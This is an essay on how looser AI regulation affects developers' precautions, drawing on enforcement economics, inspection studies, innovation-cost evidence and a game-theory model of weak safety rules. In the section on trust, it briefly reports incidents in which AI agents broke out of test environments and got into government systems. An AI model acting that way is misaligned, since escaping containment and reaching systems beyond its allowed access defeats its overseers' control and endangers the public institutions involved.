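# Looser rules for AI developers in the name of innovation, and their effect on precaution

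## How rules and their enforcement lead developers to take care

Governments have begun to place safety duties on companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires the makers of the largest general-purpose models to test what their models can do, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Governments also want AI to advance quickly, so some have postponed or weakened these duties, enforced them lightly or accepted promises instead. Supporters of these changes expect faster innovation, while critics expect developers to spend less on preventing harm. How much a developer's behaviour changes depends on why it took precautions in the first place. Economists were studying why companies take precautions long before anyone regulated AI.

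Precaution, or care, means the money, time or sales a developer gives up to make harm less likely or less severe. A developer may test a model for dangerous abilities before release, guard it against theft, or hold back a feature that customers would have paid for. The developer bears the full cost of these precautions, but other people get much of the benefit. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the loss, and a developer that considers only its own finances will ignore that loss. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality.

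Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Principles to Rules* that the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, should not be left to the industry. They acknowledge that companies already test models for dangerous capabilities and that several have published policies for extreme risks. But part of their case is that market incentives will probably push developers to spend too little on safety, and that some harms could cost more than a developer can pay.

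The law makes developers take outsiders' losses into account mainly through regulation and liability. Regulation consists of rules that a public authority sets before any harm occurs and then enforces. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, and a court usually decides whether it applies. A regulation contains a standard, which is the conduct or result it requires. It relies on enforcement, meaning whatever the authority does to detect and punish breaches.

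Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in the dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of*, compare penalties for risky acts with penalties for the harm they cause. For example, an authority can fine a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank, or the company can pay if the tank ruptures. In principle, either method produces the right amount of care. Fining the risky act works better when the company's assets are limited, because the fine has to match only the expected harm (the damage multiplied by its probability) rather than the full damage. Public enforcement also matters where victims cannot tell who hurt them. Someone defrauded by an AI-written message, for example, will seldom know which model wrote it.

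### Four ways to loosen a rule

A government can lower the standard, for instance by requiring fewer tests or exempting more companies. It can delay the date the duty takes effect. It can weaken enforcement by cutting the number of inspectors or reducing penalties, without changing the text of the law. Or it can replace the duty with a voluntary arrangement, such as guidance, a pledge, or a code that companies may sign. Governments can combine these methods, and weaker enforcement is the easiest to overlook because no legislature has to vote on it.

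Replacing specific rules with general principles may loosen a developer's duty, even if the principles sound more demanding, because a rule such as "run this test in this way" is easier to enforce than a principle such as "make the model safe". Schuett and colleagues nonetheless recommend that governments start mostly with principles for frontier models, since detailed rules would soon be out of date. Their recommendation depends on regulators and outside parties closely watching how developers apply the principles. Without that oversight, the arrangement would be close to voluntary.

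Voluntary arrangements do not always replace legal duties. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) discuss companies and individuals who modify a model that someone else built. These downstream developers are numerous and varied, and regulating all of them directly could be impractical and could stifle innovation. Voluntary guidance would keep the law narrow, and they recommend it as a first step. But they warn that it may not be enough by itself, because a downstream developer can remove safety features that the original developer put in. They expect binding duties on the original developers to be necessary as well.

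### When compliance pays

The economic theory of enforcement starts from a company that complies with a rule only when compliance is cheaper than the penalty it can expect. Write *C* for the cost of complying, *F* for the fine and *p* for the probability that the authority catches a breach. The company complies when

*p* × *F* > *C*.

The left-hand side is the expected fine. A company that is indifferent to risk would treat a 10% chance of a $1 million fine the same as a certain fine of $100,000.

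An example with invented numbers shows how the condition works. A developer can install a safeguard that costs $2 million a year. Without it, the chance of a $100 million accident in any year is 5%, and with it the chance is 1%. The safeguard therefore prevents an expected $4 million of harm a year (four percentage points of $100 million), twice its cost, and society would want the developer to install it. Suppose that the accident would fall entirely on other people. With no rule the developer compares a cost of $2 million with a benefit to itself of nothing, and does without. (If a court would reliably make it pay for the whole accident, the $4 million would be its own saving and it would need no inspector.)

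Now suppose the law requires the safeguard and sets a fine of $10 million for leaving it out. The developer installs it if the chance of detection is at least 20%, which makes the expected fine at least $2 million. If the authority loses staff and the chance of detection falls to 10%, the expected fine drops to $1 million and the developer saves money by removing the safeguard. The yearly chance of an accident then rises from 1% back to 5%, even though the law has not changed.

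The same example can illustrate the other forms of loosening. A two-year delay saves the developer $4 million and exposes other people to $8 million of expected harm. A lower standard might require only a cheaper check that costs $500,000 and reduces the chance of an accident to 4%. The developer would then comply fully with the law but prevent only a quarter of the harm that the better safeguard would. Under a voluntary arrangement there is no fine, so the developer installs the safeguard only if its own reasons for doing so, such as protecting its reputation with customers, are worth at least $2 million a year.

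Weaker enforcement need not reduce care if fines rise to compensate. In the example, a $20 million fine with a 10% chance of detection deters as well as a $10 million fine with a 20% chance, and costs the public less in inspections. Polinsky and Shavell trace this argument to the economist Gary Becker, who concluded that fines should be as large as possible and inspections rare. They add reasons not to go that far. No fine can take more than the offender owns, and very large fines impose a heavy burden of risk on those who dislike risk. But inspections cost money, so even an ideal authority would tolerate some breaches. Anyone arguing against cutting inspections therefore has to show that the added harm would exceed the money saved.

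Deterrence also weakens when the authority makes mistakes. It may clear a company that broke the rule, which makes breaking it less risky, or punish one that obeyed, which makes obeying less worthwhile. In Polinsky and Shavell's formula, the two kinds of error reduce the deterrent effect of the expected fine by the sum of their probabilities. Suppose that the authority in the example misses three in ten breaches when it examines developers and wrongly accuses one in ten careful developers. Only 60% of the deterrent is left, so the authority must examine each developer with a probability of one in three, instead of one in five, to make up for its errors. Cutting an authority's expertise can therefore weaken deterrence just as cutting the number of its inspections does.

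Even with the safeguard in place, a 1% chance of the accident remains. That amounts to $1 million a year in expected harm, and a developer that complies with the rule pays none of it. If the developer doubles the number of products that carry such a risk, the expected harm doubles too. Polinsky and Shavell generally criticize safety standards that free a company from liability once it has met them, because the company takes the required care with each unit of activity but engages in too much of the activity.

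### Two competing firms

The example so far had no competition, which can make a company less careful even when it has good reasons of its own to be careful. Suppose there are two similar developers, and an accident would now leave each with repairs and lost customers, so that the $2 million safeguard saves each of them $3 million a year. Either one, if it were alone in its market, would install the safeguard without any rule and come out $1 million ahead.

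But the safeguard also takes time. If only one firm installs it, the other reaches the market sooner, and the firm with the safeguard loses $2.5 million in profit as a result. Its rival gains only $0.5 million, because it had to offer discounts to win the extra customers. The table shows one firm's yearly gain or loss compared with a market in which neither firm takes care.

| | Rival takes care | Rival does not |
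|---|---|---|
| Firm takes care | +$1 million | −$1.5 million |
| Firm does not | +$0.5 million | 0 |

If its rival has to take care, the firm makes $1 million by taking care too and $0.5 million by not doing so. If the rival does not take care, the firm would lose $1.5 million by taking care, so it does better to skip it. When a rule binds both firms, each can expect the other to take care, so both do. If the rule is removed, each firm has to guess what the other will do, and with these payoffs it takes care only if it is more than 75% sure that the other will too. If each sees only a 50% chance of that, both drop the safeguard, although each would have been $1 million better off if both had kept it.

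Weaker enforcement can lead developers to take less care even if the rule stays in place. With a $10 million fine, a firm does better to take care, whatever its rival does, if the chance of being caught is above 15%. If the chance is 10%, a firm that expects its rival to cheat does better to cheat too.

How well a voluntary pledge would work here depends on the discount. With the numbers above, a pledge can succeed if each firm believes the other's. If the hasty firm could instead keep $1.5 million of the business it takes, carelessness would be more profitable even against a rival known to be careful, and the firms would need an enforceable rule or contract. Frontier AI may resemble this second case. Schuett and colleagues note that companies which expect the winner to take the whole market might sacrifice safety to win.

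### What happens when inspectors come, and when they stay away

Some of the best evidence on whether real companies behave like those in the examples comes from research on workplace safety. The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors tend to visit dangerous workplaces, often just after an accident. Simply comparing inspected sites with uninspected ones would make inspections look harmful, since the inspected sites have more injuries. Comparing the same site before and after an inspection would overstate the benefit, since injuries usually fall after a bad year anyway.

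From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency picked some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency had not picked. Injury rates at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% relative to the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1% to 17.7%. The cost of injuries fell by 26%, with a wide interval of 8.3% to 51.3%. The researchers found no sign of lost jobs, lost sales or more frequent closures.

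Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because inspectors often make firms keep fuller injury logs, which can make injuries appear to rise. The improvement lasted at least the five years that the study followed the firms. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, against 5.6% of the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

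Despite its title, the study was not quite a randomised trial. The researchers did not have the list from which the agency drew its names, so they built a comparison group by matching firms by industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip firms on their list. For these reasons, the US Department of Labor rates the study's causal evidence as "moderate" in its review, but accepts that the inspections caused at least part of the improvement.

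Later research on the federal agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), has produced less consistent results. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used a programme that assigned some inspections by lottery and estimated that each one led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. This is close to the California result. But Arnold Ventures, which helped to fund the team's project, reports a smaller effect from it in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. In the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, covering 13,251 workplaces, serious injuries fell by 3% at sites chosen for inspection and 4% at sites actually inspected. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), and the foundation calls it highly suggestive but "not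 yet strong evidence". Part of the gap between 4% and 9% probably arises because inspectors also visited 24% of the comparison workplaces within three years, which the 4% figure doesn't adjust for.

The Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016) found no statistically significant effect of warning letters or inspections on compliance or injuries. It combined a trial on 2,520 worksites with a comparison of sites above and below the injury rate that triggered an inspection. The report notes that its results rule out only effects larger than its margins of error. Li and Singleton's *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (2019) also used the programme's injury-rate cut-off, and found that inspections reduce serious cases. Taken together, the studies suggest, but do not establish, that inspections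 reduce injuries by between a few per cent and a tenth.

Fear of fines is unlikely to fully explain why inspections improve safety. OSHA and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee each year (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*). At a 1% chance of inspection, a $45,000 penalty has an expected cost of $450, which would persuade few employers to spend money on safety. Levine suggests that inspections may also work because the inspector points out a hazard or the visit makes managers think about safety. A government that cuts inspections loses these benefits as well as the threat of fines.

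These studies all measure how an inspection affects the inspected workplace, but the compliance condition is about the threat of inspection, which Levine said his method could not capture. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017) looked for that effect elsewhere and found that one inspection cut serious injuries by 2.2% at other workplaces of the same company, but detected no effect on other companies. Publicizing a penalty can have a wider effect. From 2009 OSHA issued press releases about large fines, and *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) estimated that a single release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 inspections would have. The American Economic Association's summary of that research, also titled *Regulation by shaming* (2020), reports 73% fewer violations within roughly three miles. Compliance did not improve where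 unions were weak, so publicity seems to have worked by giving workers something to bargain with.

The clearest evidence of what happens without enforcement comes from coal-fired power plants. During the 35-day US government shutdown of 2018–19, the Environmental Protection Agency sent its inspectors home. Zhang, Li and Khanna (2025), in *Monitoring and Enforcement and Environmental Compliance*, found that the plants emitted more particulate matter, or soot, in those weeks because they temporarily ran their pollution controls less. *Coal pollution rose in last shutdown as EPA inspections stopped*, from E&E News, puts the rise in soot at 15% to 19% above average. Emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides did not detectably rise. According to the same article, the plants report those two gases through smokestack devices that send data to the agency automatically, and the devices kept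 running during the shutdown.

The soot figures rest partly on satellite readings of particles in the air near about 200 plants, which are less direct than a meter in the chimney. The researchers write in The Invading Sea (2025), a news site, that they compared each plant's emissions during the shutdown with those on the same calendar days in other years. The result is persuasive because cold weather or high demand for electricity would tend to push up all three pollutants at a given plant, yet only soot, the one that depended on inspectors, increased. The episode was short and everyone expected the inspectors back, so it may understate the effect of a lasting cut in inspections.

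Evidence on voluntary arrangements is harder to interpret. Members of OSHA's voluntary programmes have injury rates far below their industry averages, but a low injury rate is a condition of membership, as Levine pointed out to the committee. He gave the hypothetical example of 100 firms that adopt a method with no effect. After two years some will have fewer injuries by luck, only those will qualify, and the programme will appear to have made them safer. A good safety record among AI developers that have signed a pledge would raise the same doubt, since the most careful companies may be the most likely to sign.

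### From workplaces to AI

Unlike OSHA, an AI regulator could examine every frontier developer every year, because only a handful of companies build frontier models at any time. Its position would be much closer to OSHA's for the many downstream developers who modify those models, because they would far outnumber its inspectors.

However, it would find a breach harder to recognise than a workplace inspector would, who can see when a saw is missing its guard. Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks of frontier models are poorly understood, that many safety practices are still immature, and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. In terms of the earlier example, the probability *p* of being examined might be high, but the probability of being correctly found at fault might be low.

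The size of these effects cannot be applied to AI developers. Workplace injuries are common enough that researchers can detect a 9% fall across several hundred firms. The AI accidents that worry regulators most are rare and very large, and there are too few frontier developers to compare 409 of them with 409 others. Researchers will mostly have to study what developers do, such as how long they test and what they fix before release, and infer the effect on harm from that.

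The pattern at the coal plants is the most likely to hold for AI, because it requires only that a company know what the regulator can see. The plants kept their emissions down where a meter was running and let them rise where only an inspector would have noticed. A regulator can easily confirm that an AI developer has published a safety report, but someone has to inspect the tests behind it to learn whether they were thorough. If inspections stopped, those tests are where a developer under pressure could most easily cut spending without being noticed.

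## The argument that looser rules serve innovation

Governments that loosen rules for AI developers generally argue that rules have costs, not that precaution is worthless. They say legislators overlook these costs because nobody can point to a product that a rule kept off the market. Joshua Levine makes this case in *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. An opportunity cost is whatever someone gives up by choosing one course over another. For an AI rule, Levine counts the cost of administering it and the output lost in the short run, and the inventions that never appear in the long run. He does not oppose all regulation, but he wants legislators to find out what existing law covers before they add to it.

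The British government had taken a similar approach two years earlier in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper, or formal statement of policy. Its five principles, as the law firm Macfarlanes lists them in *What does a pro-innovation approach to AI mean for UK regulation?*, were safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a means of redress. Existing regulators were to apply them within their own fields, at first without any new legal duty. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin, calls the approach "agile" in *UK Government adopts pro-innovation regulatory approach in new AI White Paper* (2023), in that the government would gather evidence and adapt as the technology changed.

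The White House used stronger language in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which also gave federal agencies matching instructions. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025), which opposes the plan, quotes its warning against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage" and its call for "removing red tape and onerous regulation".

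Britain still has no general AI law. As Jones (2026) noted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, the government left one out of its legislative programme in May 2026 and proposed a Regulating for Growth Bill instead. According to the Prime Minister's Office, in *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), the bill would strengthen regulators' duty to consider economic growth. It would also let the government temporarily suspend rules so that companies can try out new products under supervision, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. The government says this "is not about deregulation", because consumers and workers would keep their protections and regulators their core duties. But suspending a rule loosens regulation while the suspension lasts, and the bill would allow permanent changes to the law after successful trials.

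British policy has been mixed. In October 2026 the AI minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The same month the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). But on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release.

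### Rules written too early

Fast-moving technology tends to leave rules out of date, which Joshua Levine calls the "pacing problem." A law that set detailed tests for the chatbots of 2023 would have barely covered the agents that companies use now. Schuett and colleagues accept this point when they recommend starting with broad principles for frontier models.

Waiting to regulate is also risky, which Eguiluz and colleagues explain through the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life its harms are hard to foresee, and by the time they are obvious the technology may be so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. Some AI decisions are especially hard to reverse. For example, once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy, and regulators can't recall those copies later.

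The pacing problem is a good reason to avoid detailed technical requirements, but not to avoid a duty to report serious incidents, because reports would supply the evidence that an "agile" government says it needs. In November 2026 a parliamentary committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026). More than three years after the white paper, Britain still relied largely on what companies chose to tell it.

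### What rules cost, and who pays

Complying with a rule often involves fixed costs, such as a legal team or an audit, that are harder for small companies to bear. A rule that costs every developer $1 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $1 billion and 20% of the revenue of one that earns $5 million. Joshua Levine adds that large companies know this and may lobby for complicated rules to keep competitors out.

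Some of the best measurements of how regulation affects innovation come from France, where many labour rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below that threshold. Firms usually patented more when demand for their products rose, but those just under 50 employees responded much less, apparently because growing would have brought them under the rules. The economists fitted a model of the whole economy to these data and estimated that the rules reduced total innovation by 5% to 6%. Most of the lost innovation was incremental, and the rules affected radical inventions much less.

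That loss is real, but much smaller than the word "stifling" suggests. The estimate comes from labour rules, which do not aim to make inventions safer, and extending it from firms near the threshold to the whole economy depends on the model. Laws often exempt small AI developers to spare them the fixed cost of compliance. The French result suggests that a few would stay small to keep the exemption, though a company planning to spend billions on a frontier model is unlikely to do so.

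A study of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, found a far larger effect. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half. Few people had used most of the apps that left. The researchers worried mainly about the apps that nobody launched, since developers cannot tell in advance which will succeed. Their model put the long-run loss to consumers at about a third of the value they got from apps. These estimates rest largely on a comparison of the market before and after the law, so other changes at the store could explain some of the fall. They also leave out the value of the extra privacy.

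Comparisons of whole economies are less informative. Joshua Levine points out that 36 of the world's 50 largest technology companies are American and three are European, and that venture capital investment in American start-ups in 2023 was 165% greater than in the EU. He blames Europe's precautionary rules for the gap. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google were giants before the GDPR took effect, so their lead cannot be a result of it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford attributes most of the gap to Europe's fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets.

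*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), which draws on Bradford's work, is the fullest reply to the case for looser rules. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that deregulation does not bring the lasting technological lead, faster innovation or greater national security that its supporters promise. He contends that good rules can speed companies up by making clear what the law requires.

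Abiri's evidence for this is thin where it concerns AI. He cites IBM's report that common standards for recording where data came from cut the time it needed to clear data for use by 58% for outside data and 62% for its own. That describes a company's internal procedures, not the effect of a law. As early evidence about AI regulation, he also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets, which include cryptocurrencies. Another of his examples is Tesla, which grew up under California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles. That rule created demand for a new product, which a duty to test AI models before release would not do. He also concedes that badly designed rules cause delay, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, under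 which 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs.

Both sides can easily overstate the evidence on sandboxes. Abiri reports that firms which completed testing in the UK financial regulator's sandbox received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, and treats this as proof that regulation helps innovation. The British government used the same figure to promote its AI Growth Lab, a plan to let companies test AI products under relaxed rules, as ITPro reported in *The tech industry reacts to the UK's AI Growth Lab*. Yet Abiri also cites research by Cornelli and colleagues that put the increase in funding at 15%. Much of the difference probably arises because the regulator admits promising firms, which would have attracted investors anyway. A sandbox also combines looser rules with closer supervision, so its success would not show that either works alone.

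### What delay costs

The strongest argument for looser rules is that delaying a useful product harms the people it would have helped. The Prime Minister's Office notes that British hospitals took more than four weeks to report on nearly 750,000 scans in the past year, because demand is growing faster than the number of radiologists. Each four-week delay in starting cancer treatment raises the risk of death by about 10%. If AI can read scans well and a rule keeps it out of hospitals, some patients will die because of the rule, though nobody will be able to tell which deaths it caused.

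The economic gains could also be very large. Joshua Levine cites forecasts from banks and consultants that AI could raise world output by between 2% and 10% within a few years. Even a 2% gain would be worth roughly $2 trillion a year, so delaying all of it by a month would cost about $170 billion.

But few rules would postpone all of it. If a law made a developer spend a month testing its next frontier model, hospitals and businesses could keep using the models they already had, and most are still learning what those models can do. A shortage of radiologists caused the backlog of scans, and the figures don't show how much AI regulation contributes to it. The rules that keep AI tools out of hospitals are mainly medical device rules, so relaxing a frontier developer's duties would do little for the patients in that backlog.

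Drug regulation has a much longer record, which shows both the benefit and the drawback of checking products before they are sold. Thalidomide, which doctors gave to pregnant women, left more than 10,000 babies with severe physical abnormalities, and in 1962 the United States responded by requiring stricter trials. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the new law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching American patients. His estimate is contested, partly because new drugs also became rarer in countries that had not changed their laws.

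Some of the delay came from a shortage of staff. In 1992 Congress let the US drug regulator charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. Abiri reports that the median review time fell from 26.6 months before the change to about 9.9 months in the most recent period. This doesn't prove that review doesn't hold back innovation, since it compares faster review with slower review, not with no review. But it does mean that where a company needs permission before it can sell, cutting the regulator's budget is a bad way to help innovation, because the company waits longer for approval. By contrast, an employer whose factory is already running faces less pressure when there are fewer inspectors.

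### Rival countries

The AI Action Plan presents AI as a race, and companies have made the same argument. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". On this view, a country gains nothing from its precautions if a less cautious country builds the same technology first.

Reynolds made a different version of the argument for Britain, which has few frontier developers of its own. He told the BBC that if Britain regulated alone it might lose access to the best models, and that rules with nobody to regulate are as bad as a market with no rules (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Officials also fear that a new regulator could make the government's AI Security Institute lose the early access to American systems that it needs to test new models. Constantin reports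 that Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, takes the opposite view and holds that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Developers would presumably weigh the cost of complying against what they earn from British customers. A duty that matched one they already met in the EU would add little to that cost, but an unusual British requirement might well delay a launch.

China also has binding rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, that include security assessments before release. Abiri cites a report that the rules delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. Later models often passed the assessments within weeks.

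The American lead also did not widen while those rules were in force. On a website where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though American AI companies attracted $109 billion in private investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. Abiri concludes that any lead a country gains by abandoning safety rules will soon vanish.

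These measurements stop in February 2025 and may exaggerate how far the gap had closed. Abiri also cites a test of general knowledge on which the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3, but scores converge as the best models approach full marks, even if one model is still more capable. In December 2026 the best Chinese models with downloadable weights were still some months behind the American leaders. This supports Abiri's claim that leads are short, but it also supports those who worry about losing one, because a rule that delayed American developers by six months could eliminate their lead. Abiri accepts that giving up safety rules could be rational if even a brief lead were decisive, for example in defence.

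Abiri also warns that loosening rules would put tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons into more hands. But if dangerous abilities spread between countries within months, one country's restraint would delay them only briefly. This objection applies less to rules on later steps toward an attack, such as a duty on companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which Abiri wants to keep. Screening would help no matter whose model the buyer had used.

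### Customers, reputation and existing law

Those who favour loosening also doubt that developers would become careless without AI-specific rules. Customers avoid products that fail, investors dislike scandals, and general laws on fraud, discrimination and negligence already apply. *The UK's AI Growth Lab*, by the law firm Howard Kennedy, describes a British approach of managing AI's risks within existing frameworks.

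Research on share prices suggests when a company's reputation will make it careful. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied 585 American companies that the authorities had pursued for misstating their finances. The companies lost over 7.5 times as much value through damaged reputations as through all the legal penalties. But in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies that had broken environmental laws lost about as much market value as the legal penalties took, so damaged reputations explained little of the loss. Investors who have been lied to can refuse a company money it will need again, while most victims of pollution have no business to withdraw from the polluter.

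AI developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent wrong answers, outages and leaks of customers' data. They have much weaker commercial reasons to stop a criminal from using a model against a hospital that never bought it, and existing law helps only if the victim can prove whose model was used.

Trust is a partial exception, because an accident at one company can put people off AI altogether. The parliamentary committee argues that Britain won't get AI's benefits if people don't trust it. It says that trust has been damaged by recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems. Developers as a group therefore gain from being careful, though each bears only part of the damage its own accident would do to the industry.

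### Safer products through innovation

New technology is often safer than what it replaces, and a rule that slows the replacement can lead to deaths. For example, Eguiluz and colleagues report that the chance of a fatal crash on a flight in the United States or Canada was about 1 in 25,000 in 1959. In recent years it has been about 1 in 29 million in the United States or the EU. They credit increasingly strict regulation, while an advocate of looser rules could credit jet engines, radar and flight simulators. The trend alone can't separate the two effects, because regulators often required equipment that engineers had recently invented, and engineers learned from investigators' crash reports what to invent next.

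The same could happen in AI, since a more capable model may follow safety instructions better or find flaws in software before criminals do. But it may also be better at exploiting those flaws, whereas making airliners faster and larger did not make them useful to a new class of attackers. Whether a new model is safer on balance therefore depends partly on how much its developer spends on safeguards, and looser rules put that spending at risk.

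### Whether the gain is worth the loss

Yong Suk Lee, Benjamin Larsen, Michael Webb and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar surveyed more than a thousand American managers and randomly chose some to read about a form of AI regulation first. Larsen reports in *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* that those managers rated safety, privacy, discrimination and transparency as more important than the others did, and were less inclined to adopt AI. Because the researchers assigned the reading at random, it probably caused both differences.

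The result partly supports both sides, since even the prospect of regulation can make managers think about harm and can also put them off a useful technology. But the managers were deciding whether to use AI in their businesses, not how carefully to build it, and they were stating intentions in a survey rather than spending money. The experiment also could not show which uses they would have dropped. The fall in adoption would itself be a safety benefit if they gave up the riskiest uses, but if they gave up harmless ones because the law sounded complicated, society would lose their benefits without avoiding any harm.

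No study has yet measured both the innovation gained and the care lost when a government loosens a rule for frontier developers, so nobody can say whether the trade is a good one. If a month of testing did cost the world $170 billion, it would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a $17 trillion disaster by more than one percentage point. If the month cost only $1 billion, because people kept using existing models in the meantime, cutting that chance by 1 in 17,000 would be enough. People who agree about everything in the studies above can still disagree about whether to require the test, because they guess differently about what a delay costs and how much danger the testing would remove.

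## A model in which weak rules make AI products less safe

When two companies share the work of making a product safe, a weak safety rule can leave it less safe than no rule would. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, July 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that this can happen because a weak rule on one company can lead the other to do less. Both sides of the argument about innovation tend to assume that a weak rule is at least better for safety than no rule.

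In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, published in Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gives the example of software that summarizes doctors' notes. A large developer trains a general-purpose model, tests it and builds in safeguards. A medical software company, the deployer, then adapts the model for clinics, checks its summaries and monitors its errors. If the law required only the deployer to meet a safety standard, the developer might leave more of the safety work to the deployer. Laufer compares this to food suppliers who relax their checks because restaurants have to inspect every ingredient.

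### How the game works

The model is a game in which a developer and a deployer move in turn. A regulator first announces a floor, or minimum level of safety, for one of them, both or neither. The developer then decides how much to invest. The deployer sees the result, decides how much to add and takes the product to market, where the two companies split the revenue in a fixed proportion. Either company can withdraw, in which case neither earns anything. The deployer's floor applies to the finished product, so any safety the developer has already provided counts towards it.

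The published game covers investment in performance as well as safety. In a preprint with the same title, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) also analysed a simpler game with safety alone, in which the payoffs are:

*U*(developer) = δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²

*U*(deployer) = (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here β₀ is the safety of the developer's model and β₁ is the safety of the finished product. Each unit of safety in the finished product brings in revenue *r*, and the developer gets a share δ of it. The constants *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. Each company's payoff is its share of the revenue minus its own costs. Those costs grow with the square of the safety the company adds, so adding twice as much costs four times as much. The payoffs in the full game have the same structure.

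Suppose that *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. With no rule, each extra unit of safety earns the deployer 0.5. The marginal cost of safety rises as the deployer adds more, reaching 0.5 per unit at 0.25, so it stops there. The developer knows that the deployer will add 0.25 to whatever it receives, so the developer faces the same trade-off and also stops at 0.25. The finished product's safety level is 0.50, and each company earns 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

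### How a weak floor backfires

Now suppose that a regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.40 and makes the deployer alone responsible for meeting this minimum. The product already exceeds it. But if the developer now invests nothing, the deployer can no longer stop after adding 0.25 and must reach 0.40 by itself or leave the market.

The developer then earns 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20, up from 0.1875. The deployer earns only 0.5 × 0.40 − 0.40² = 0.04, but it would earn nothing by walking away. The product ends at 0.40 instead of 0.50. Without the rule, the developer would have gained nothing by holding back, because the deployer would have stopped at 0.25, leaving the developer with 0.125.

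With these numbers, a floor on the deployer alone backfires if it lies between 0.375 and 0.50. If it is lower, the developer would lose too much revenue by investing nothing, so neither company changes its behavior. If it is higher, the product has to be safer than it was with no rule. At worst, the product therefore loses about a quarter of its safety. The range also depends on how the companies split the revenue. If the developer received only a fifth, the range would be 0.45 to 0.50, because a company with a small share spends less on safety to begin with and so has less to save.

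Laufer and colleagues proved that the effect is not peculiar to one set of numbers. Their theorem covers every game with quadratic costs (costs that rise with the square of investment, as above) in which both companies would invest in both safety and performance without any rule. In every such game, some floor on the deployer alone, slightly below the safety that the product would have reached anyway, makes the product less safe. (The published theorem puts the floor just below the developer's own unregulated level, but in the example that would be just under 0.25, where a floor changes nothing.)

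The exact condition concerns how safety and performance affect each other's cost. For each company, let *c*(αα) be the cost coefficient for performance, *c*(ββ) the one for safety, and *c*(αβ) the extra cost of pursuing both together. Let *r*(α) and *r*(β) be the revenue from a unit of each. The theorem requires that

*c*(αβ) < min[ √(*c*(αα)*c*(ββ)), *c*(αα)*r*(β)/*r*(α), *c*(ββ)*r*(α)/*r*(β) ].

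In the model, weak rules make AI products less safe if safety work lowers the cost of improving performance, leaves it unchanged, or raises it slightly. If safety work raises that cost so much that a company would rather pursue performance alone, there may be no safety investment for weak rules to reduce.

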